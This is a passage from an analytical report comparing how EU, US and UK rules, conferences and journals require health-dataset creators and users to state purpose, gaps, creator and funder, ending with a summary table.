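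Comparable experiments with health data are hard to find. Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed experts about what they expected from a Healthsheet, and Heinke and colleagues collected survey ratings of blank templates, so neither study shows what users do with a completed one. Researchers could use the ward example to test whether a specific purpose changes what users do. They could give every developer the same intensive-care records and the same task, but tell half that the purpose was to study critically ill adults and half that it was "research". They could then count how many in each group asked for ward data before training a model.

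## Which laws, conferences and data providers require these answers?

None of the main European or American rules requires the creators of a health dataset to answer all the Motivation questions. Most of the rules apply to someone else, such as a company that trains a medical tool on the data or a researcher who applies to use it. The rules most often require naming whoever is responsible for the dataset, tool or project, usually its creator. They require a statement of purpose less often, funding details less often still, and an explanation of gaps only rarely.

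### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 law, sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical tools. Article 10 requires developers' data governance to cover how the data used to build these systems was collected, where it came from and, "in the case of personal data, the original purpose of the data collection".

The Act therefore separates the data's original purpose from the purpose of release. A company that trained a model for hospital wards on intensive-care records would have to know that staff first recorded the data while treating critically ill patients. Repeating that the database was released "to support research" wouldn't meet this requirement. Article 10 also requires developers to take account of the setting in which the tool will run, as far as its intended purpose demands. They therefore need both halves of the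 comparison in STANDING Together's item 2.3b, although the Act doesn't require them to publish it.

Article 10 also covers gaps, but these are gaps or shortcomings in the developer's own data. Developers have to identify any that would prevent them from complying with the Act and work out how to address them. A company could report that its data included too few frail patients without mentioning anyone else's dataset.

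Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to include, where relevant, "datasheets describing the training methodologies and techniques and the training data sets used". These should cover the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the data were obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. Annex IV doesn't list the funder, though the dataset's creator might come under provenance. The Act doesn't prescribe a template for the datasheets.

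Regulators and the independent bodies that assess products before sale read this documentation. A hospital that buys the tool gets instructions for use, which have to include information about the training data only where appropriate. A developer could therefore document the data's original purpose in full without any hospital seeing it.

These requirements don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or setting health insurance prices, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A device counts as high-risk under this second category if device law requires an outside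 body to assess it, as it does for most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients.

Even then, many tools will not be covered. The Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its developer later changes the design significantly. It also exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so a university team that releases a dataset and a demonstration model has no duty under Article 10. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate change to the medical device laws, under which these requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

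### Purpose limitation in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must tell people what the purposes are and keep a record of them.

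This resembles van der Lei's "first law" of medical informatics but is much less strict. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, a controller considers:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could mean for those people
- which safeguards are in place, such as encryption

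The GDPR treats scientific research with suitable safeguards as compatible with the data's original purpose. Under its preamble, research includes technological development and privately funded work. Health data need a separate legal ground because the law treats them as especially sensitive, so a hospital can't rely on compatibility alone.

Suppose the hospital in the delirium example had collected memory test results to plan patients' care. Using them to develop a warning model could qualify as research. Selling patients' names to a company that markets memory supplements would not, and it would also fail most of the tests above.

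The GDPR is a weak substitute for a datasheet, though. It is meant to protect the people in the data, so a controller can comply fully by stating a purpose as vague as "providing health care". The controller owes that answer to patients and the regulator, so a developer who downloads the data later may never see it. The law doesn't cover truly anonymous data. A controller also doesn't have to disclose the funder unless the funder receives the data.

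### Descriptions under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU law that will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make many of their datasets available for secondary use. It took effect in March 2025, but most of the rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029, and those on some types of data, including genetic data, from March 2031.

Data holders will have to describe each dataset to a national health data access body and check the description at least once a year. The body will publish the descriptions in a catalogue. A description must cover the data's source, scope, main characteristics, nature and conditions of access, but it doesn't have to state the dataset's purpose, the gap it was meant to fill or who funded it. The Commission is due to set out the minimum elements in more detail by March 2027, so it could still add these.

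Funding does determine whether a dataset needs a quality and utility label, which will be compulsory for datasets produced with public money and voluntary for others. The holder therefore has to know whether public money paid for the data, but the label must cover things like documentation, technical quality and coverage of the population. A reader could infer from a compulsory label that some public body had paid, but not which one.

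The law requires more of people who apply for data than of those who hold it. A hospital could describe its records without saying why it made them, but anyone who applies for them has to choose from a list of permitted purposes, which includes training and testing AI, and explain the intended use and its expected benefits. Some purposes are forbidden, such as using the data to exclude people from insurance.

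### Source attributes in American health software

In the United States, the closest equivalent is a rule about software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so most have it. ONC (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians reported having a certified system.

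In January 2024 ONC issued a rule, HTI-1, that introduced transparency requirements for predictive tools in this software. Since January 2025, developers have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended use and patients, known risks, training data and performance. People often call this information a model card. Developers have to provide it even for another company's tool if they supply that tool as part of a certified product, as ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains.

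The attributes include a funding source. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, mentions it among the contents of the model cards. The idea predates HTI-1. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) lists a funding source among the existing requirements for clinical decision support, along with the developer and release date.

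But the question is about who funded the tool. For tools based on published evidence, such as a reminder that follows a treatment guideline, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) asks for the "funding source of the technical implementation". Suppose a software company pays its own engineers to build a sepsis alert and trains it on a public database that the NIH funded. The correct answer would be the company, so a hospital would not learn who paid for the database or whether a drug company helped choose the patients in it.

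HTI-1 also requires attributes that describe the training data more directly, namely its inclusion and exclusion criteria and its relevance to the setting where the tool will run. The description of relevance is similar to the comparison between the intensive-care database and the ward, and a hospital can use it without access to the data. However, a developer can describe relevance without stating why the data were first recorded.

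### The decision to remove them

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would end these requirements. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC says it aims to "fully remove" the model card requirements. The law firm Covington says the proposal would also end the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, and that the public had until February 27, 2026 to comment.

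ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule also removes the model card requirement. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office. The source attributes are therefore still a formal requirement in early December 2026, but only for a few more weeks.

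The older funding requirement for guideline-based tools may also be removed. Pennic's list of removed paragraphs includes the one that contains it, although most of the debate has been about predictive tools.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC mainly argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that ONC cited a lack of evidence that the cards were clinically useful, and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

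A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some people pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* describes the requirements as among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care.

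ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse who gets a sepsis alert at night has no time to read about training data. But that is a better reason to move the cards off the clinical screen than to abolish them. A purchasing committee might read a card once, before the hospital signs a contract, and that could affect thousands of patients. To settle the matter, someone would have to find out how often committees used the cards and whether they rejected or changed a tool as a result.

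The estimated saving doesn't settle it either. The $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, and Pennic explains that it is the present value of $108.1 million a year, continuing forever, at a discount rate of 7%:

$$\frac{108.1}{0.07} \approx 1{,}544 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the saving comes from dropping the model cards, and there is no matching estimate of any harm the cards might have prevented.

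Nonalgorithmic illustrates the loss with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The companies involved are paid partly out of the savings from denied requests, a conflict of interest that people would want to know about. But the example doesn't quite fit the funding attribute, which covers who paid to build a tool, not how its owner makes money from it. A question about competing interests, like the one in STANDING Together, would be more likely to reveal the conflict.

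Once HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital that wants these answers will have to ask for them in its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system can probably insist on getting them, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the seller offers. The small hospital is also less likely to have staff who could test the tool.

### Conferences and journals

Since 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has required authors who submit a new dataset to its datasets track to include a file in Croissant, the machine-readable format that CroissantMiner tries to fill in. The compulsory fields include a name, a description, a licence and the creator. Authors can mention the dataset's purpose in the description but don't have to. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for intended uses, limitations and biases, but none for the funder or the gap the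 dataset was meant to fill.

The conference does require authors to disclose their funding and competing interests in the paper's acknowledgments. They must leave these disclosures out of the anonymous version that reviewers read, since a grant number could identify them, so reviewers judge a dataset without knowing who paid for it. This may not matter much, given how little difference disclosure made to reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Anyone who later downloads the dataset with its Croissant file has to find the paper to learn who funded it.

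Medical journals are stricter about funding. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which asks authors to name their sources of support and explain what role, if any, the funders had in designing the study, collecting and interpreting the data, and writing the report. If the funders had no role, the authors should say so. For a paper that introduces a dataset, this goes further than the 2021 datasheet, which has no question about the funder's role.

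A paper that uses someone else's dataset may leave out who funded that dataset. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, covers the source of the data, the reasons for using them and how representative they are. It also covers the funder and the funder's role, but only for the present study. A team that trained a model on MIMIC-IV would name its own grant and could leave out whoever paid for the database. Several papers could use the same company-funded dataset, and all of them might truthfully report public funding.

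Journals that specialise in describing datasets come closest to requiring the full Motivation section. *Scientific Data*, which published the MIMIC-IV paper, expects authors to explain a dataset's goals, put it in the context of earlier work and describe how others could reuse it. This isn't quite the same as asking what gap the dataset fills, but it is hard to do well without mentioning what already exists. The journal can reject papers that omit this information, so it has more power over dataset creators than a voluntary template does, but only over those who want to publish there.

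### Data use registers in the United Kingdom

British data providers put the question of purpose to the user. When a hospital trust, biobank or other data custodian lets researchers use its records, it may list the project in a public *data use register*. In *Improving transparency in the use of health data for research* (2022), the UK Health Data Research Alliance, which brings these custodians together, set a standard for such registers. The standard has seven compulsory fields:

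- the organisation that signs the contract for the data
- the project's title
- a summary in plain language, with the problem and objectives
- a statement of the expected public benefit
- the date of the latest approval
- the names of the datasets
- whether users work in a secure environment or receive a copy

Researchers provide the answers when they apply, and custodians publish them, mainly for patients and the public. The Alliance wanted custodians to update registers almost immediately, or at most three months late while they improved their systems. It also wanted private or delayed entries to be exceptions, and members of the public to review decisions to delay.

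The project's funder is only in the longer, recommended list. This is odd, because the Alliance quotes an earlier report in which the public expected clear statements of users' funding, partly to guard against "hidden agendas". The Alliance kept the minimum list short so that custodians with few resources could meet it, and chose fields that applications already cover. But a custodian could easily add the funder's name to an application form, and it would be shorter than the statement of public benefit.

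The standard is not a law, but the Alliance expects its members to meet the minimum and says that national bodies have a legal duty to publish this kind of information. In 2022, almost half of the organisations it had looked at had no public register. In a survey completed by 60 people, 93% were at least somewhat in favour of the standard, but people who answer a survey about data registers are likely to care about them already.

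A register shows what people have actually asked to do with the data, whereas a datasheet's creators have to guess who will use it and why. If 40 approved projects used a hospital's heart scans and none used its menopause records, a funder could see that the menopause records were getting little attention. The Alliance hoped that registers would help funders find such neglected areas. But because registers show only what researchers asked for, they can't reveal a need that no existing dataset could meet.

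Registers also depend on somebody approving each project. Schuetz and colleagues explain that Stanford's wearable dataset is free to qualified researchers who click to accept an agreement. This makes the data easy to get, but there is probably no detailed application from which to write a public entry about each use. A provider that wanted both easy access and a public register could ask for two sentences about the project before the download starts, though some researchers in a hurry might answer less honestly.

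### Creators come first and gaps come last

The table below compares the rules. "Tool" or "project" means the answer is about the AI tool or research project, not the dataset.

| Rule | Who answers | Purpose | Gap | Creator | Funder | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Tool developer | Original purpose | Only in the developer's own data | Perhaps, under provenance | No | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
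| GDPR | Data controller | Yes | No | Controller's identity | No | In force |
| Health Data Space descriptions | Data holder | No | No | Perhaps, under source | No | Most apply from March 2029 |
| HTI-1 | Software developer | Tool | No | Tool | Tool | Ends December 28, 2026 |
| NeurIPS | Authors | Not as a separate field | No | Yes | In the paper only | In force |
| Medical journal editors' recommendations | Authors | No separate requirement | No | Authors' names | Yes, with the funder's role | In use at many journals |
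| UK registers | Data user | Project | No | Project | Optional | Voluntary standard |

Five of the seven rules require the name of whoever is responsible for the dataset, tool or project, because regulators and editors need someone to hold to account. Four require a purpose, but "purpose" has at least three meanings among them. In the AI Act it means why someone first collected the data, in HTI-1 what a tool is for, and in the UK registers what a researcher plans to do. A person could comply with all three and still not explain why a team assembled and released a particular dataset, which is the first question in the 2021 datasheet.

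Three of the rules require the funder's name, and two of those apply to people who publish research. Journals have decades of experience with sponsored drug trials, while the European laws were written mostly to protect patients' privacy and safety. A regulator who can inspect a tool's test results may see little need to know who paid for the training data, but the earlier watch example suggests that a sponsor's choice of patients can make those results look too good.

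None of the rules in the table requires a creator to show what existing datasets lack. A regulator has to decide whether a tool is safe, which doesn't depend on whether its training data were the first of their kind. Funders have the strongest reason to ask, since they could otherwise pay for the same dataset twice. Grant reviewers routinely ask what a project would add to earlier work. Applicants answer before collecting any data, but the application usually stays in the funder's files. Funders could publish that answer with the finished dataset, so creators wouldn't have to answer the question again from memory.
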